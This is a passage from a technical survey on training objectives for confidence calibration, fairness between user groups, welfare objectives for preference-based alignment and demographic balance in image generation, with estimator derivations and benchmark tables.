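After correctness training, the ECE and the Brier score on HotpotQA were both 0.37, equal to the model's error rate, because the model stated nearly full confidence every time. RLCR's ECE of 0.03 is about what a perfectly calibrated model would show on 1,000 questions spread evenly over the bins. The reward affected calibration more than the written analysis did. Without the analysis, the RLCR model's ECE was 0.09, while adding an analysis to the correctness-trained model lowered its ECE only to 0.34.

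However, a model that always stated a confidence of 0.62 would also be almost perfectly calibrated here, with a low ECE and a Brier score of 0.235. RLCR scored 0.21, so its confidence carried some information about individual answers, but not much. In a second experiment, on mathematics, RLCR and the second model both had an ECE of 0.10, but the second model was better at telling right answers from wrong ones. It gave a random correct answer a higher score than a random wrong one 78 percent of the time, compared with 67 percent for RLCR. Outside the training data, RLCR's calibration error remained large.

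### Other ways to train the confidence

A model that writes its confidence as text gets a reward only for the values it writes. If it nearly always writes 95 percent, it has little chance to learn that 60 percent would score better. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) replaces the written value with a target that mixes the response's correctness with the success rate among several rollouts for the same question. The paper proves that the question's true success probability remains the best confidence under any strictly proper rule.

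*Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) reads the confidence from the network as a differentiable number, so training does not depend on which values the model writes. *RL-ARC* (2026) keeps the written confidence and the Brier score, but also asks the model for its confidence in its reasoning.

*Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) computes separate advantages for the answer and the confidence, so that neither reward overwhelms the other. Its confidence target is also a mixture of the group's accuracy and the rollout's own correctness, but the penalty is the absolute distance from the target instead of the squared distance. This changes the best confidence from the mean of the targets to their median. Suppose 70 percent of rollouts are correct, the mixture weights its two parts equally, and the model cannot tell its right answers from its wrong ones. The targets are then 0.85 for correct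 rollouts and 0.35 for wrong ones. The median is 0.85, which is overconfident, while a squared penalty would give the mean, 0.70, which matches the accuracy.

### A Brier gradient from sampled answers

Some models choose from a list of options and compute a probability p(a) for each option a without writing any text. Gan, Lee and Kang (2026), in *SanSi*, train such a model by sampling 32 options from its own distribution and giving each one the reward

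d(a) − p(a)

where d(a) is 1 for the right option and 0 for the others. The trainer treats the reward as a fixed number and does not differentiate it. The expected policy gradient is then

Σ p(a) (d(a) − p(a)) ∇log p(a) = Σ (d(a) − p(a)) ∇p(a) = −½ ∇ Σ (p(a) − d(a))²

which is the direction that lowers the Brier score, at half strength. Subtracting the group's mean reward only multiplies it by 31/32, since one sample does not affect another's reward. The witness advantage for matching a distribution has the same form, but it has to estimate p(a) from the other rollouts.

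Gan and colleagues do not divide by the group's standard deviation, because with two options this would erase how far p(a) is from the outcome. Suppose that among questions the model cannot tell apart, option A is right 70 percent of the time. Without the division, the upward pushes on p(A) are proportional to 0.7(1 − p(A)) and the downward pushes to 0.3p(A), so they balance at p(A) = 0.7. With the division, every push has the same size however far p(A) is from the outcome, and p(A) rises toward 1 because upward pushes are more frequent.

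After 200 steps of supervised training, the researchers switched to this reward. They compared the result with fully supervised training on the sum of cross-entropy (the usual classification loss) and the Brier score. On about 10,000 test questions, accuracy was 71.7 percent with the reward and 72.0 percent without it. The ECE was 0.076 with the reward and 0.093 without it, and it was lower with the reward in all three pairs of runs. However, the model gave a confident answer to 21.6 percent of unanswerable questions with the reward, compared with 17.5 percent without it.

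Sampling probably did not cause the improvement in calibration, because the new reward also dropped the cross-entropy term. In a separate test, supervised training on cross-entropy alone gave a higher ECE of 0.104. *Narrow Decision Models* (2026) points out that a trainer who knows the right option can minimize the scoring rule directly and reach the same optimum without sampling noise. Sampling is useful when the trainer sees only the result of the chosen option, such as whether a message reached the right department.

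### Calibration within subgroups

A model can be calibrated overall but miscalibrated for every user. If it always states 0.8 and is right 90 percent of the time for one half of its users and 70 percent for the other, the errors cancel. Optimizing the Brier score encourages distinguishing the two halves, because stating 0.9 for the first and 0.7 for the second would lower the score by 0.01. But this incentive is weak for small subgroups. If the model is overconfident by 0.3 for 2 percent of users, correcting the error lowers the overall score by only 0.0018.

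A developer who requires calibration within every subgroup must therefore measure the gaps directly, which brings back the nonlinear problem with less data for each average. Ten confidence levels and 20 subgroups make 200 bins, so a batch of 1,000 answers leaves about five in each. In a perfectly calibrated bin with 50 percent accuracy, the uncorrected squared gap would average 0.05, which is about the square of a 0.22 gap.

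The pairwise estimate remains unbiased if the trainer compares only answers from the same subgroup. But with 20 equal subgroups, only about one pair in 20 is usable, so the estimate is much noisier.

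## Fairness between groups

A model can be calibrated for every group of users and still serve one group worse than another. Fairness measures compare the groups' outcomes directly. Let r be 1 if a person gets a favourable outcome, such as a loan or a helpful answer, and 0 otherwise. Lowy, Baharlouei and colleagues (2021), in *A Stochastic Optimization Framework for Fair Risk Minimization*, work with two common definitions:

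- Demographic parity: E[r | A] = E[r | B]. Favourable outcomes are equally common in both groups.
- Equalized odds: E[r | A, y] = E[r | B, y] for every true label y. For loans, the approval rates must match among people who would repay, and also among people who would not.

Demographic parity can reduce accuracy when the distribution of true labels differs between groups, which is the usual argument for equalized odds. Both criteria compare averages over subgroups, and each of these averages is a ratio of expectations.

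### Gaps that sampling creates

Suppose groups A and B both have a true rate of 0.5, and a batch contains four people from each. Each measured rate has a variance of 0.25/4 = 0.0625. The errors are independent, so the squared gap between the measured rates averages 0.125, although the true gap is zero. Without noise, a squared gap of 0.125 would require a true gap of about 0.35.

*De-biasing "bias" measurement* (2022) shows that common measures of disparity, including some in open-source fairness tools, exaggerate differences between groups in this way. *Artificial Intelligence/Operations Research Workshop 2 Report Out* (2023) points out that, as a result, developers may make a model less accurate by adjusting it unnecessarily, and they cannot fairly compare different ways of dividing people into groups.

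The earlier correction for squared calibration gaps also works here, with one term for each measured rate, a and b:

(a − b)² − a(1 − a)/(n_A − 1) − b(1 − b)/(n_B − 1)

This is a U-statistic, and its expected value is exactly the true squared gap. In the example that value is zero, so the estimate is often negative. The workshop report follows the convention of replacing negative estimates with zero. In the example this would bring back a bias of 0.070, more than half of the original, so a trainer should keep the negative values.

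A simpler exact estimator splits each group in two and multiplies the gap in the first halves by the gap in the second halves. In the example its standard deviation is 0.25, compared with 0.19 for the U-statistic. With n people per group, outcome variances v_A and v_B, and a true gap d, the variance of the U-statistic is

4d²(v_A + v_B)/n + 2(v_A² + v_B²)/(n(n − 1)) + 4v_A v_B/n²

If the true gap is 0.1, both rates are near 0.5 and each batch has 100 people per group, the estimate of the squared gap has a standard deviation of about 0.016, which is larger than the true value of 0.01. One batch therefore gives little information about the gap, and training has to average out the noise over many steps.

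To reduce the squared gap in a language model's outputs, a trainer can give each rollout the reward

−2 × (mean outcome of its own group − mean outcome of the other group) × r

The mean of the rollout's own group should leave out every rollout for the same prompt, for the same reasons as with calibration pairs.

### Batches without a group

If group A makes up 2 percent of users, 27 percent of random batches of 64 users contain nobody from A, and another 36 percent contain exactly one member. *Controllable Pareto Trade-off between Fairness and Accuracy* (2025) cites missing subgroups as a reason the fairness loss can drift when language models train on minibatches.

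Skipping batches with no one from A leaves the measured rate for A unbiased, because the number of people present is independent of their outcomes, but recording a missing group's rate as zero biases it. The corrected squared gap needs at least two people from each group, and only 37 percent of these batches have them. If the trainer drops the fairness penalty from the rest, the penalty's gradient still points in the right direction on average, but the penalty has only 37 percent of its intended weight.

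Stratified sampling draws a fixed number of people from each group. This prevents empty groups and makes every denominator a known constant, but with four people from each group, the average squared gap is still 0.125. Stratified sampling also changes the main objective unless the trainer reweights the ordinary loss. If A fills half of each batch instead of 2 percent, the trainer has to multiply the loss by 0.04 for members of A and by 1.96 for everyone else.

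Stratification also requires group labels. *EQPO* (2025), a variant of GRPO for clinical models, has a version that infers the groups by clustering when labels are missing. Equalized odds needs a separate stratum for each combination of group and true label. For calibration within groups, the strata depend on the model's stated confidence, so nobody can fix them in advance. The number of groups can also exceed the batch size. One dataset that Lowy and colleagues use has 18 yes-or-no attributes, which define 262,144 combinations.

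### Min-max methods for classifiers

Lowy and colleagues avoid estimating each group's rate within a batch. Their method, FERMI, penalizes the exponential Rényi mutual information between a classifier's decision and a person's group:

Σ p(j, k)² / (p(j) p(k)) − 1

Here p(j, k) is the share of people who are in group k and receive decision j, and the sum runs over all pairs. The penalty is zero only under demographic parity, and a conditional version covers equalized odds. For two groups and a yes-or-no decision, the penalty equals the squared gap between the groups' rates of favourable decisions, multiplied by P(A)P(B)/(p(1 − p)), where p is the overall rate of favourable decisions. With equal groups and p = 0.5, the multiplier is 1. If A is 2 percent of the population and p is still 0.5, the multiplier is about 1/13, so a trainer who wants to protect a small group needs a much larger coefficient.

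The squares and the division by p(j) make the minibatch gradient biased. FERMI uses the auxiliary-variable method described earlier and replaces each term of the sum with

max over w of (2w p(j, k)/√p(k) − w² p(j))

The group shares p(k) come from a single count of the dataset. For a fixed w, even one example gives an unbiased gradient. All examples share the same table of w values, so the values do not go stale.

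Lowy and colleagues prove that FERMI reaches a point where the gradient's length is at most ε after about 1/ε⁵ gradient evaluations, at any batch size, if the overall probability of every decision stays above some fixed minimum. Without that condition, it needs about 1/ε⁸. Methods that use running estimates with momentum need only about 1/ε⁴ samples when the objective is built from a few overall averages, so FERMI's advantage is its unbiased gradient rather than its convergence rate.

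*f-FERM* (Baharlouei, Patel and Razaviyayn, 2023) extends the method to a family of divergences that includes Kullback–Leibler and total variation. For total variation, an auxiliary variable u handles the kink in the absolute gap |d|. The gap equals the maximum of ud over all u between −1 and 1, and for a fixed u the gradient of ud has no plug-in bias, even at d = 0. The general guarantee is 1/ε⁸, which improves to 1/ε⁵ for the chi-squared divergence, which FERMI uses.

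Both papers tested classifiers on Adult, a dataset for predicting whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. With batches of one, the three rival methods that Lowy and colleagues tested did no better than randomly replacing predictions with the most common label. FERMI with batches of four came close to its results with the full dataset. Baharlouei and colleagues defined four groups by gender and race, and found that their method stayed consistent at batch sizes of 2, 8 and 64 while competing methods deteriorated. No single divergence was best in every experiment.

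A neural network that detects toxic comments gave a similar result. With batches of 128, FERMI and an older method, MinDiff, achieved similar tradeoffs between errors and the gap in false positives across religious groups, but FERMI did better with batches of 16. In a related test, the researchers trained a network to recognize coloured digits without relying on colour. FERMI with batches of 64 outperformed all the other methods, even when they used batches of more than 1,000.

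FERMI also did best when every method used the full dataset at each step, which eliminates minibatch bias, so some of its lead has another cause. But the lead grew as batches shrank, as one would expect if this bias was harming the other methods.

### A benchmark of constrained training

Instead of penalizing a gap, a trainer can set a limit on it. Kliachkin, Lepšová and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Stochastic Approximation Algorithms for Fairness-Constrained Training of Deep Neural Networks*, compared algorithms that minimize a classifier's loss while keeping the difference in average loss between groups within a set range. The limit itself is linear in the two averages, so any bias comes from how an algorithm uses them:

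- Stochastic Ghost finds each update by solving a small optimization problem on the batch. The solution is a nonlinear function of the batch averages, so the algorithm applies randomized multilevel Monte Carlo to it.
- SSL-ALM adds a squared penalty for violating the limit. It takes the size of the violation from one sample and its gradient from another, which removes the bias exactly. ALM is the same method without a smoothing term.
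- Switching Subgradient reduces the loss while the measured violation is within a tolerance, and otherwise reduces the violation.

The main test was to predict income for about 18,000 people in Oklahoma, divided into white and non-white groups. Each batch used to estimate the limit had equal numbers from both groups. The table shows averages over ten runs on test data. Lower is better, and each fairness figure is half the gap between the groups. Predictive parity means that people with the same prediction have the same true rates in both groups.

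| Method | Demographic parity | Equalized odds | Predictive parity | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fairness term | 0.098 | 0.155 | 0.061 | 0.209 |
| Fairness penalty | 0.091 | 0.141 | 0.056 | 0.211 |
| Stochastic Ghost | 0.086 | 0.123 | 0.057 | 0.239 |
| ALM | 0.058 | 0.114 | 0.221 | 0.244 |
| SSL-ALM | 0.083 | 0.108 | 0.046 | 0.223 |
| Switching Subgradient | 0.103 | 0.168 | 0.066 | 0.212 |

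Kliachkin and colleagues call ALM and SSL-ALM the best compromise, but on the test data this is true only of SSL-ALM. ALM had the highest error rate and by far the worst predictive parity. Stochastic Ghost varied more between runs, as one would expect from a multilevel estimator. The standard deviation of its equalized-odds figure was 0.059, compared with 0.018 for SSL-ALM. The exact method of two independent samples was simpler and steadier here.

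Switching Subgradient kept the loss difference smallest during training, yet its decisions were no fairer than those of the unconstrained model. Equal average losses do not guarantee equal approval rates. In a second test, with five groups defined by marital status, the constrained methods and an ordinary penalty performed similarly, but the penalty needed more tuning. None of these algorithms has a convergence guarantee for this kind of constrained neural network.

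### Welfare over groups

A model can close a gap by treating the better-off group worse. Welfare objectives avoid this, because they never fall when one group's expected reward rises and the others stay the same. With μ_k as the expected reward of group k, two common choices are

worst-off group: min over k of μ_k

Nash welfare: Σ log μ_k

Exponentiating the second objective gives the product of the expected rewards, the form that *Multi-User Dueling Bandits* (2026) uses for individual users. Ganesh and Aggarwal place both objectives in one family, Σ μ_k^(1−α)/(1 − α). This family gives the plain sum at α = 0, approaches Nash welfare as α approaches 1, and approaches the worst-off objective as α goes to infinity.

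The gradient of Nash welfare weights each group by 1/μ_k, so a group that averages 0.1 counts nine times as much as one that averages 0.9. *Fair Algorithms with Probing for Multi-Agent Multi-Armed Bandits* (2025) gives reasons for choosing Nash welfare: it penalizes inequality more gently than the worst-off objective, and multiplying the rewards by a constant does not change the best policy.

With a right-or-wrong reward, μ_k = 0.1 and 100 samples from the group, the plug-in weight 1/μ_k is about 10% too high on average. A running estimate of μ_k removes most of this bias, because there are usually only a few groups and each batch can update the estimates for all of them. With β = 0.1, the bias falls to about 0.5%, not counting the error from lag.

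The minimum of two groups' rates has a kink where the rates are equal. In the example with four people from each group, the lower measured rate averages 0.36, even though both true rates are 0.5. A trainer who always updates on the group that looks worse will also stop short of equality. If the best policy requires 70 percent of updates to go to group A, training settles where A looks worse 70 percent of the time. With 100 people per group, this means a gap of about 0.04 between the true rates.

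Learning a set of weights is steadier, because the minimum over groups equals the lowest weighted average, Σ w_k μ_k, over all weights that sum to one. (This is distributionally robust optimization with groups in place of single examples.)

### The logarithm of an average and the average of logarithms

Suppose an assistant serves two people. Policy 1 uses a coin toss each day to decide which person gets a reward of 1 and which gets 0.1. Policy 2 always gives both 0.4.

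| Policy | Sum of logs of average rewards | Average of the daily sum of logs |
|---|---|---|
| 1: coin toss | 2 log 0.55 = −1.20 | log 1 + log 0.1 = −2.30 |
| 2: always equal | 2 log 0.4 = −1.83 | 2 log 0.4 = −1.83 |

Policy 1 is better if the logarithm applies to each person's long-run average, and Policy 2 is better if it applies to each day's outcome. Researchers in multi-objective reinforcement learning call the first criterion scalarized expected returns and the second expected scalarized returns. *Expected Scalarised Returns Dominance* (2021) recommends the first if people benefit from many runs of a policy and the second if only a single run matters to them.

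Expected scalarized returns correspond to the expected score of a set, which has an unbiased policy gradient. Only scalarized expected returns have the plug-in problem, because they correspond to the score of a distribution. *It's a matter of timescale* (2026) recommends expected scalarized returns when fairness concerns complete individual outcomes. Comparisons between large groups of users usually concern averages over many conversations, so they require scalarized expected returns.

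A problem can be hard to solve even when an unbiased gradient is available. Fan, Tian and Peng (2022), in *Welfare and Fairness in Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, prove that even approximately maximizing expected Nash welfare is computationally intractable in environments small enough to list every state in a table. They propose a modified form of Q-learning, which outperformed methods that maximize weighted sums of the rewards in their experiments.

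### Language models for users who disagree

Developers often train language models with a reward model, a network that predicts which of two responses people prefer. If users disagree, a single reward model averages their preferences. *MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) proves a lower bound on the resulting error for a group. The bound grows as the group's preferences become more distinctive and its share of the data shrinks. In the paper's test with two groups of simulated users, the reward model predicted one group's choices with 70 percent accuracy when the groups were the same size and 42 percent when the other group was ten times as large.

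Their method sorts users into clusters, trains a reward model for each cluster, and at every step updates the language model to increase the expected reward of the cluster where it is lowest. They tested it on Tulu2-7B, with GPT-4 simulating the users and judging the answers. The table gives percentage win rates against the untuned model for three pairs of user groups. In the last row, the second group in each pair is the minority.

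| Training | Pair 1 | Pair 2 | Pair 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MaxMin | 57.5 / 60.0 | 54.5 / 56.0 | 57.8 / 55.6 |
| One reward model, equal groups | 56.0 / 52.0 | 53.7 / 54.0 | 55.9 / 52.6 |
| One reward model, 10:1 | 55.1 / 45.1 | 54.0 / 46.0 | 56.0 / 45.0 |

MaxMin raised the minority's win rate by 10 to 15 points over the 10:1 models. However, Chakraborty and colleagues describe training MaxMin's reward models on evenly divided users, so the middle row is the fairer comparison. Gains over that row range from 0.8 to 8 points, on only 50 test prompts. The researchers did not compare MaxMin with maximizing the average of the two reward models, so using separate reward models may explain part of the gain.

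Both welfare objectives also depend on the zero point of each group's rewards, which preference data cannot determine. A reward model trained on comparisons learns only differences between rewards. Adding 5 to all of one group's rewards would leave every predicted choice the same but could change which group counts as worst off. The trainer therefore has to choose a common zero point, such as each group's average reward under the original model.

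*Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (2026) starts from this limit of comparisons. It measures distortion, the worst-case ratio between the best achievable average utility and the utility a policy delivers. Its algorithm, GLHF, learns one policy that takes the user's group as an input, so the groups do not have to share a compromise. The distortion guarantee holds for every group at once, but the data required grows in inverse proportion to the smallest group's share. On human coffee ratings and synthetic ratings, GLHF had lower distortion in every group than methods that ignore group membership.

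Other papers change the objective or what it applies to. *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* (2024) trains directly on comparisons and can mix the worst group's loss with the average loss, because optimizing only the worst case can harm average performance. *Fairness Aware Reward Optimization* (2026) applies demographic parity and related constraints to the reward model, which is a classifier of preferences, rather than to the generated text. *GTAlign* (2025) considers a user and a model rather than groups of users. It rewards a product of their welfare and reports 7.2 percent higher social welfare on average.

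*Information-Consistent Language Model Recommendations through Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2025) penalizes differences in information content between a model's answers to male and female versions of the same question. It trained Llama-3.2-1B with three generations for each version in a batch. If the measure were instead a yes-or-no outcome with a true rate of 0.5 in both groups, samples this small would show an average squared gap of 0.17.

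### The mix of people in generated images

An image generator asked for "a photo of a CEO" may show mostly one kind of person. Here the aim is for the people shown to match a target distribution, rather than for the model to serve different users equally well. *Finetuning Text-to-Image Diffusion Models for Fairness* (2023) trains a generator with a loss that moves the attributes of its images toward that distribution. The loss uses optimal transport, which matches a batch of images to the target with the least total change. Other losses keep the content and faces close to those in the original model's images.

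The paper rejects a fixed split, which would require each batch to match the target exactly. A balanced generator produces eight men and eight women in only 20 percent of batches of 16, so a fixed split would usually penalize a correct model. The optimal generator would still match an even target, by symmetry, but with a squared penalty and an 80/20 target, the optimum would move to about 82/18.

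*Multi-Axis Max@K Reinforcement Learning for Representative Diversity in Text-to-Image Generation* (2026) scores sets of images instead. The original model, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, generated mostly faces that a classifier labelled white, while sets of 16 images from the trained model covered all five racial labels. But a diversity reward can also make a nearly balanced attribute less balanced. The original model scored 0.986 on gender balance, which fell to 0.935 with the new method and to 0.746 with GRPO using a count-based reward.

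Developers can also control the mix without training. In *Who Defines Fairness?* (2026), the user chooses the proportions, and a language model rewrites the prompt into versions that name a skin tone or another attribute. *Training-Free Debiasing of Diffusion Models via CLIP-Guided Denoising Optimization* (2026) adjusts the numerical representation of the prompt while the image forms. Choosing a group before generating each image is a form of stratified sampling. If the images follow their prompts, the mix matches the target without a gradient estimate.
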